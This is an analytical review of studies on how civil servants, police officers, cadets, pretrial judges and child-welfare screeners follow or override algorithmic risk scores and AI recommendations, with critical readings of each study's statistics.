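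Participants saw a table with a short evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. The evaluation was good for one teacher, mixed for another and bad for the third. The researchers told some participants that the scores came from a machine-learning algorithm and told the rest that they came from consultants. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

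The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the bad evaluation never got the lowest score, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The researchers had in mind Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good record.

Participants counted as following the score if they dismissed the teacher who had scored 4. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that more participants would follow the score when it came from an algorithm, and they used that difference to test for automation bias.

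| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of following the score in the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means people followed the algorithm less.

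About one citizen in ten followed the score, whether an algorithm or consultants had produced it, and about eight in ten dismissed the teacher with the bad evaluation. In the two citizen experiments combined, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 10.5 per cent followed the consultants' score. The confidence interval for the algorithm figure runs from about 8 to 15 per cent, so a large preference for the algorithm is unlikely, but a small preference for either source is possible.

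The civil servants were even less willing to follow the score, especially when it came from the algorithm. The gap between 4.8 and 8.6 per cent is hard to attribute to chance (p = .006). This is algorithm aversion, the opposite of what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted.

### The teacher's name

In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the surname of the teacher who had scored 4. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. If stereotypes affect how people use advice, participants should give the low score more weight when the teacher is called El Amrani. The researchers tested this only on participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

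| Share who followed the low score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| **Citizens, both** | **8.6%** | **12.3%** |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| **Civil servants, both** | **8.3%** | **5.0%** |

The citizens behaved as predicted, but the evidence is weak. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.95 to 2.40, which includes 1 (no difference). If names made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 4 per cent of the time in the predicted direction (p = .042, one-sided) and about 8 per cent of the time in either direction (p = .083, two-sided). The researchers registered their prediction in advance, which is a fair reason to use the one-sided figure. But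 the civil servants then showed a gap in the opposite direction, so it is hard to justify ignoring that possibility.

Forty-seven of 383 citizens followed the low score for El Amrani, and 35 of 409 followed it for a Dutch teacher. Among those who had read the task properly, the rates were 9.5 per cent and 7 per cent, a smaller gap that was no longer significant even on the one-sided test.

Almost all of the gap came from citizens who thought consultants had produced the score. With the algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow both kinds of advice selectively, since the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p = .147). That is possible, but their data contain little direct evidence that people used the algorithm's score selectively. The data also don't support their prediction that an algorithm would make the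 bias worse by making prejudice look objective.

Selective adherence would still matter a great deal if officials did it. Suppose a fraud tool wrongly flags 100 claimants with Dutch names and 100 with Moroccan names, and officials clear 60 of the first group but only 40 of the second. Sixty people with Moroccan names would then face a wrongful investigation, compared with 40 with Dutch names, even though the tool made the same number of mistakes about each group. Managers would see officials overriding half of the wrong flags and might think oversight was working. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see a similar pattern in American pretrial courts, where judges have overridden risk scores differently for black and white defendants.

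### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants answered the survey just after a scandal involving an algorithm and discrimination. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims, partly on the basis of nationality. Employees then checked the flagged claims by hand, sometimes asking the family for more information. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up.

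A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey of civil servants opened on 2 February.

The manual checks failed to protect these families. The national data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, according to a Dutch newspaper report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc quote. They regard the scandal as a real case of selective adherence. It may be, but officials who trusted every flag equally would also have harmed mostly minority families, because the algorithm flagged those families more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often officials cleared wrongly flagged families of each background.

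Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also use the scandal to explain the results of the third experiment. They think it made civil servants more suspicious of algorithms and more alert to discrimination. Sixty-three per cent of participants said they knew that public bodies used algorithms, and a third of all participants named the scandal when asked for an example.

If the scandal caused the aversion, civil servants who did not know about government algorithms should show less of it. Among the 498 who did not know, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .431). The researchers take this as support for their explanation, but on its own it is weak evidence, because the algorithm was still followed less often and a group of 498 is too small to rule out a real difference.

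Comparing these 498 civil servants with the other 847 is more informative. If the 498 were split evenly between the two kinds of advice, then about 3.6 per cent of the others followed the algorithm and about 8.5 per cent followed the consultants. On that assumption, the two groups followed the consultants at similar rates, but those who knew about government algorithms followed the algorithm less often. In the citizen experiments, which took place before the scandal peaked, familiarity with government algorithms had no significant effect. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but it rests on about 30 people who followed the algorithm, and civil servants who know about such systems may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

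The reversed ethnic pattern is harder to explain. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider whether professional training makes civil servants less prejudiced, but doubt it because other researchers have found discrimination among trained officials. They also consider social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. The civil servants had a particular reason to want to look fair because a panel linked to the government had invited them. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a genuine reaction to the scandal is more plausible.

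Their data cannot distinguish between the last two explanations. A civil servant who has become more careful about discrimination and one who wants to appear careful would give the same answer in a survey, but they might behave differently with a real file. The researchers also had no answers from civil servants before the scandal for comparison. Even if the change was genuine, they could not tell how long it would last.

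### Why the teacher experiments do not rule out automation bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared responses to the same advice from two sources. This comparison cannot detect officials who defer too much to both. Deference to both was low in these experiments, but the task made it easy to disagree with the score.

In the teacher experiments, the written evaluation appeared beside the score in the same table, so participants did not have to look for it. In this respect the experiments were more like Skitka's written scenarios, where students were shown both readings, than her flight simulator. They provide little evidence about a caseworker who would have to request a medical report to discover that the computer is wrong, and none about omission errors.

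The task also had no right answer, so it is impossible to calculate over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants were told that the score was 95 per cent accurate but had no such figure for the personnel officer's opinion. Anyone who took that claim seriously had a good reason to follow the score. The nine in ten who rejected the score might have shown sound judgment or ignored the better evidence.

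No group saw the written evaluations without a score, so the researchers could not measure how many decisions the score changed. Between 6 and 11 per cent of participants dismissed the third teacher, who ranked last in neither source. Some participants who appeared to follow the score may also have chosen carelessly or for reasons of their own.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn against dismissing automation bias. Their participants saw one score in one imaginary case, whereas pilots and doctors have worked with reliable automated systems for years. The researchers expect that officials may defer more after long experience with a system that is usually right.

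### Police officers and their own judgment

Officials may also judge advice by whether it fits their own experience. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and in each case chose which of two places to go to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

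The researchers first interviewed officers to find out which place most would choose. Cash-machine robbers, for example, usually escape in fast cars by the motorway, so officers would want to block the road leading to it. The system randomly recommended either the place officers would expect or the other one. Sometimes it also gave a short reason, such as that robbers often flee by the motorway.

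The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation in line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their professional judgment, by about 0.38 points on average (p = .003). Explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. But recommendations that went against the officers' usual judgment still scored above the midpoint of the scale, so officers were not dismissive of them.

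The evidence about what officers did is weaker. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the recommendation, a result that was only just statistically significant (p = .045). At that rate, an extra 0.38 points of trust would raise an officer's chance of following the advice from 50 to about 52 per cent. Agreement with the officer's own view could have a larger effect, regardless of trust. An officer who already wants to go to the motorway will go there whatever the computer recommends, so advice to go there would be followed without having changed the decision.

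The experiment included a group that received no recommendation, which would have shown where officers go unaided. Selten and colleagues left this group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. Officers who saw unexplained recommendations that matched their judgment also reported more trust in technology generally than those who saw unexplained recommendations that contradicted it. The researchers considered this imbalance too small to matter, but it was up to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, which is not small compared with the effect they found.

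Preferring advice that fits one's experience is often sensible. An officer who knows how robbers escape has evidence that the computer may lack, and giving it weight can prevent a commission error. But she will also tend to miss the computer's mistakes when they match her own. If the police train a system on past patrols that concentrated on one neighbourhood, officers who share the belief behind those patrols are unlikely to question a recommendation to go there again. Selten and colleagues point out that officers would distrust a fairer system when it contradicted their assumptions.

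In a more recent experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), 12 police officers and 180 lay people used a prototype that predicted crime hotspots. Participants often fell into confirmation bias, and here too, no form of explanation led them to trust the system appropriately. Twelve officers are too few to show much about the police in particular.

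Interviews suggest that front-line officials, too, rarely just do what the computer recommends. Snow found in *From satisficing to artificing* that officials most often combined an algorithmic tool with their own judgment, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. However, interviews may miss some cases of deference, because officials can't report contrary evidence they never noticed.

### West Point cadets and the public

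Unlike the tasks in the teacher and police experiments, identifying aircraft has a correct answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed 9,000 adults in nine countries ten pictures of aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

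People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge produces overconfidence in AI and that more knowledge corrects it. But these figures include changes after both correct and incorrect advice, so a lower rate does not by itself mean better judgment.

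In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. When the pictures were easier and came with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 per cent.

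Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public would follow it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets clearly did better, but both groups kept their own answer most of the time.

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. Like the Dutch citizens, the cadets responded in much the same way to AI and human advisers.

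Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. They infer that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this. The researchers say they counted only trials where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, which should be a fraction of the total. Yet they counted 1,592 trials for the public, about as many as all the easy pictures the public saw with AI advice (about 1,580). The cadets' count matches their total in the same way.

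The count therefore seems to include people who started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Cadets were probably in this position more often, since they got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets' true rate of under-reliance could therefore be lower than the public's. The same problem does not account for their resistance to wrong advice, because cadets more often started with the right answer and so had more opportunities to switch to a wrong one.

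The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI tools. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the experiment does not identify what about the cadets made the difference.

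## Pretrial judges and risk scores

Most experiments on officials use invented cases, but pretrial courts offer evidence from real ones. Two American trials randomized whether the judge saw a risk score. Judges in both trials often rejected the tool's recommendation, and seeing it changed only a small share of their decisions. A simple theory of automation bias would predict more deference. But judges may still reject advice they should follow, and the evidence on that is less favorable to them.

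### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers built with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use it statewide, according to the justice council of Dane County, Wisconsin (Dane County CJC, 2024). The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or gender.

From these facts the tool produces three results, which Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe:

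- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date;
- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest;
- a flag, either on or off, for the risk of a new violent offence.

These tools add up points. In a simplified example, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and two for a missed court date in the past two years. Someone with all three has four points, which a conversion table might turn into a score of 4 out of 6. The score ranks him above people with fewer points, but it does not mean he has a four-in-six chance of missing court.

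Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and supervision. It uses a set of rules, called a Decision Making Framework, that combines the scores with state law, local resources and the community's tolerance for risk. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different jurisdictions, and a judge who rejects a recommendation may be disagreeing with local policy rather than with the prediction.

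The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the Wisconsin trial. She decides whether to require cash bail (money the defendant must deposit with the court before leaving jail), how much, and whether to add conditions such as monitoring. She also has information that the PSA lacks. A police officer's sworn statement describes the arrest, and the defence lawyer may tell her about the defendant's job, family and years in the area. This information alone should make some overrides better than the tool's recommendations.

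"Release" below means that the judge required no cash bail. The defendant may still stay in jail, for example because immigration officials have asked the jail to hold him.

### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A 2011 law made the assessment mandatory and introduced a recommendation that judges set no money bail for lower-risk defendants. Judges could still set bail in these cases but had to give a reason.

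Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared decisions before and after the law to see what it did in practice, because earlier research had mostly predicted what risk tools ought to achieve. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet.

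Even at its largest, the law's effect was small. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that releases rose by 4 percentage points, compared with the 37 they would have expected if judges had followed the tool. The 13-point figure covers only people who did not have to post bail. Many of them would presumably have posted it and been released anyway, which would explain why total releases rose by less.

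The law took effect across Kentucky at once, so the before-and-after comparison has no control group of Kentucky judges, and its estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed bail decisions in 2011. The later decline is even harder to interpret, because judges, police practice and the mix of defendants could all have changed over five years.

Even so, the decline fits poorly with the theory of learned trust, which predicts that people check a system less as they get used to it, whereas Kentucky's judges followed theirs less over time. The feedback judges receive may be one reason. When a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, everyone can see the mistake, but when she detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. A judge who follows lenient advice for five years will therefore see some of its failures but almost none of its successes.

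### Advice as cover

The economist Albright used the Kentucky law to study why judges follow recommendations. A recommendation might change a judge's prediction of what the defendant will do. It might also reduce the blame she faces for a visible mistake, because she can point out that she followed the advice.

Courts often introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers cannot tell their effects apart. Kentucky judges already had the scores when the recommendation came in 2011, so it gave them no new information about any defendant. If recommendations work only by improving predictions, this one should have changed nothing. If they work by protecting judges from blame, lenient decisions should have become more common where the recommendation was lenient.

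Albright tested this by comparing how bail decisions changed for defendants on either side of the score cut-off after June 2011, when only those below it began to get a lenient recommendation. An overcrowded jail, for example, would push judges towards release for both groups, so it would not explain a difference between them. The lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which fits the idea that they give judges cover.

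The rule on giving reasons offers another explanation, because it made disagreeing with a lenient recommendation take more effort. Protection from blame and the added effort would both lead to more lenient decisions below the cut-off, so the comparison cannot separate them. Neither requires the judge to think the computer is more accurate than she is, so a warning about computer error would do little about either.

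Judges need more protection from blame when an election is near. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement did not make the public noticeably safer. Trust in the algorithm does not easily explain this pattern, since there is no reason for trust to rise before an election and fall again after it.

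### Uneven overrides by race

Albright also reports, in slides on the study, that judges departed from the lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. As a result, even if the recommendations treat the two groups alike, a larger share of the Black defendants need money to get out of jail.

This gap resembles selective adherence, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for but did not find among Dutch civil servants. But defendants with the same score can have different case files. The police statements may describe different conduct, or defence lawyers may have had less to say for one group. The gap could also come from differences between courts. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient advice more readily than judges elsewhere, white defendants across the state will benefit more even if no individual judge treats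 the two groups differently. That would still be unfair to Black defendants, but retraining individual judges to handle race differently would not fix it.

In laboratory experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that lay participants also used risk scores unevenly by race. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite that work, together with Stevenson's, as consistent with selective adherence. The experiments were an early sign that an algorithm and its user can produce a bias together. They are now mainly of historical interest, because lay participants lack a judge's experience and her reasons to worry about the result, and there are now records of what judges do.

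### Two randomised trials

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them. In the other cases, the judge got no printout. The officials who ran these hearings were commissioners, though most papers on the trial call them judges.

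In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

The Utah trial is larger and newer. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The trial randomized defendants rather than cases. Utah's judges made their first decision without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer spoke. They read the charges, the officer's statement and any criminal records they chose to look up, and half of the files also contained the PSA.

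The rates below are calculated from the two trials' published tables. The Utah calculations use the published percentages as shares of all cases in each group, which is the interpretation that fits random assignment.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| **Dane County** | | |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
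| Release when the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| **Utah** | | |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 80% | 72% |
| Release when the tool did not recommend it | 15% | 16% |

Seeing the PSA raised the agreement rate by about six percentage points in both places. In Dane County the rise was small but unlikely to be chance, with a standard error of 2 points. Judges there matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when they didn't see it and 76 per cent when they did. Most of the matching decisions would have been the same without the PSA, so a county that had only the 76 per cent figure might overestimate how much its judges deferred to it.

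Dane County's judges were more lenient than the PSA, and Utah's were much harsher. Without seeing the PSA's recommendation, Utah's judges set cash bail for four in five of the people it recommended releasing. When they saw the recommendation, they still set cash bail for about seven in ten. As a result, the share of all defendants released rose from about 18 to 24 per cent.

Judges in Dane County became stricter with people the tool rated as risky and more lenient with the rest. These shifts cancelled out, so judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the tool. The changes were larger for some groups. Among people with a score of 5 for risk of a new arrest, release without bail fell from 58 to 45 per cent, while bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 per cent, according to the trial's final report, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation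 of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

These trials measured the effect of making the PSA available in a courthouse, which differs slightly from its effect on the judge's own thinking. In Dane County the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see it too. A prosecutor who sees a high score may ask for more bail, and the judge may be responding to that request. Utah's judges heard from no lawyers before deciding, so the similar rise in agreement there suggests that lawyers' arguments do not fully explain the effect.

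The same judges also handled cases both with and without the PSA, which complicates the comparison. A judge who learns from the printouts that missed court dates raise the risk score substantially may start giving them more weight in every case, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it is. Or she may tire of the printouts and stop reading them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how such changes in judges' responsiveness could distort the estimated effect.

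### Whether decisions improved

Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed judges' decisions separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent offences. For each outcome, they counted a decision as correct if the judge released someone who would avoid it or set cash bail for someone who would not. This is difficult to measure because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it.

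Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people. Because chance formed the groups, about the same number in each would behave well if released, though researchers don't know that number. If 600 people in one group are released and behave well, and 620 in the other, then about 20 fewer people in the second group got cash bail unnecessarily. Researchers can therefore calculate whether the PSA led to more or fewer mistakes, but not how many mistakes the judges made in total.

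Seeing the PSA made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy on any of the three outcomes, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants taken separately. The researchers also found no sign that judges overrode the tool more accurately when they could see its advice.

The final report had similar results. While their cases were pending, 28 per cent of people in the PSA group had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The shift towards the tool's advice did no measurable harm, but officials had hoped for improvements in at least some of these outcomes.

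Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that the choice between release and bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have helped judges little.

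*Triage Score* develops this second point into a criticism of risk scores in general. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Bail might keep one defendant out of trouble, have no effect on another, and get a third into trouble, perhaps because he loses his job while in jail. All three could have the same score, so a judge who followed the tool and set bail for everyone with that score would help only one of them.

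Imai and colleagues give no single answer on whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah, because that depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail. Judges who saw the PSA set bail less often, so their decisions look better the more harmful one considers bail to be. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime may find the same results ambiguous.

Dane County ended randomization before it had the final results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from a county manager, announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final results is dated four years later.

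### Whether judges override the right recommendations

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used bail decisions in one US city to test how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, 15 of whom would go on to miss court or commit a crime. A judge who overrides the tool and detains 20 of the 100 at random would detain about three of those 15. A judge who can spot the tool's mistakes should detain more than three. Most of the judges in this city apparently did no better than random, despite having met the defendant or read about the arrest.

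Angelova and colleagues dealt with the selective-labels problem partly by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar defendants more or less by chance. This method requires more assumptions than a randomised trial, so the exact figure of 90 per cent is somewhat uncertain.

The result seems to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the tool would have done worse than the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that letting the PSA's recommendation decide every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants, and more mistakes overall for missed court dates and violent offences. They also tried Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date, on the same facts, and it was too harsh as well.

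Both results can be true, because a lenient judge can make fewer mistakes than a harsh tool without being able to spot the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool recommends bail for 100 people, only 25 of whom would be arrested again if released. A judge who follows it makes 75 mistakes. If she releases 50 of the 100 at random, she will release about 12 who are arrested again and hold about 38 who would not have been, which is 50 mistakes. Her random overrides remove a third of the errors because the tool recommends bail too often, and the county could get a better result by adjusting the tool's cut-off.

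How much this matters depends on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that judges alone were preferable to the PSA alone only when an unnecessary bail decision was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent offences, judges alone were preferable even when unnecessary bail was counted as only about a third as bad as releasing someone who commits such an offence. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

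### What frequent overrides mean

People who see frequent overrides as healthy can point to several of these findings. Dane County's judges avoided unnecessary bail that they would have imposed by following the PSA, and they kept using their own judgment when they received its scores. About one judge in ten in Angelova and colleagues' study did at least as well as the algorithm when overriding it. Judges are also accountable for their decisions, as a foundation's scoring formula cannot be, and this matters to a defendant who wants someone to listen to him.

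A judge may also have aims that the tool leaves out. Acting on those aims is easier to defend at sentencing than at a bail hearing, where the law largely confines judges to the risk of misconduct. Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing, and Stevenson and Doleac use the state as a second case study beside Kentucky, arguing that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges' use of the scores varied widely and that their attitudes to them were divided. A sentencing judge who thinks a young man less blameworthy because of his age may reject a high score without doubting the prediction, so it would be wrong to count that decision as an error.

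Variation of this sort also defeats one of the main purposes of a risk tool, which is to make similar cases come out alike. If one judge gives youth a lot of weight and another gives it none, a defendant's sentence depends on which judge he gets. The bail studies are more worrying, because judges deciding bail are supposed to pursue the same aim the tool was designed to serve. Kentucky's judges overrode lenient advice more often for Black defendants, judges facing re-election changed their approach for the campaign, and most judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied did about as well as if they had chosen their overrides at random.

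On balance, the bail evidence fits inconsistent use of the tools better than skilled correction of their errors. This doesn't mean judges should always follow the recommendations. In Dane County, the recommendations were too harsh and the underlying scores gave judges little useful information, so always following the tool would have jailed more people for no clear benefit. In Utah, following it would have meant far fewer people needing bail, and whether that is good depends on how harmful one thinks bail is.

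For the same reason, a court cannot sensibly set a target for overrides until it has checked how the tool performs locally and which judges improve on it. Angelova and colleagues showed that a court can identify those judges where cases are assigned more or less at random. A minority of judges in their study improved on the algorithm, so restricting every judge's overrides equally would block good overrides along with bad ones.

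## Child-welfare screeners and risk scores

The bail studies showed that judges often override a tool, but they seldom showed which of its recommendations were wrong. Researchers came closer to identifying such errors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave child-welfare staff wrong risk scores for some reported families. Staff still investigated many high-risk families whose scores were far too low, so the low scores seem to have caused few omission errors. The evidence is less reassuring about families that the tool wrongly marked as high-risk.

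### How the Allegheny tool works

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how staff used the first version:

1. A caller reports a concern, and a screener writes down the allegation.
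2. The screener looks up the family in the county's databases and judges how much danger the children are in now and may face later.
3. The screener recommends either investigating the family ("screening in") or not ("screening out").
4. The screener runs the tool, which links county records on the children and adults in the report, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal records and use of public mental-health services. A score from 1 to 20 appears.
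5. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the decision.

Screeners do not always make a recommendation before seeing the risk score. In at least one case that Cheng and colleagues observed, the screener apparently saw the score first.

The score is based on two predictions about each child. One is whether someone will report the child again within two years if the county doesn't investigate. The other is whether the county will place the child in foster care within two years if it does investigate. Each prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest one in the family. If one child scores 1 and 15 and another scores 10 and 3, staff see 15. Neither prediction is about abuse itself, so a child could score high partly because people keep calling the hotline.

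A foster-care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in" flag. A supervisor can override the flag by documenting the reasons, but a screener cannot. State law required staff to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. In cases where staff had a choice, 29 per cent of children qualified for the flag between August 2016 and May 2018, and supervisors screened out 21 per cent of those who qualified.

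### The wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a fault in a risk-scoring tool to test whether child-welfare staff followed wrong scores. When the tool looked up a family, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with a long criminal record could look like someone with none. Some scores came out too low and others too high, but most were right or nearly right.

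The researchers later recalculated the scores from the proper data, treated the results as correct, and compared them with the scores staff had seen. This method has a weakness, because records change as a case goes on, for example when the county identifies a different adult as the perpetrator. The researchers doubt that such changes affected the scores much. But if investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, staff would look better at spotting high-risk families than they were.

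A wrong score can mislead only people who use the tool, so the researchers first checked whether staff had changed their decisions after its launch. Staff investigated 71 per cent of cases that qualified for the flag on the recalculated score, up from 58 per cent before the launch. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, so they were choosing different families.

The researchers then compared cases with similar displayed scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate.

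When families should have had the flag, staff also investigated them at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, such as a 6 instead of a 19.

These investigations often proved worthwhile. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services to more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The county decides whether to offer services after someone has visited the home, although its decision is not an independent measure of danger.

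The fault did not affect what staff knew about the caller's allegations, and they could still open the county's records themselves and find the history the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason staff resisted the errors.

Staff may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the errors were not random. Families with scores that were too low received services more often than families with the same recalculated score and no error. Their situations were probably more serious in ways that the tool did not measure, and the calls about them may have been more alarming. A screener who took an alarming call seriously would have investigated without questioning the score. That still avoids an omission error, but it takes less skill than recognising a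 wrong score.

### Wrong warnings

The first paper also presented staff as resisting wrong flags, because they investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases but only 57 per cent of those with a wrong flag. This gap is weak evidence because the second paper, which used slightly different data, had only 41 cases with a wrong flag. With so few cases, the 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

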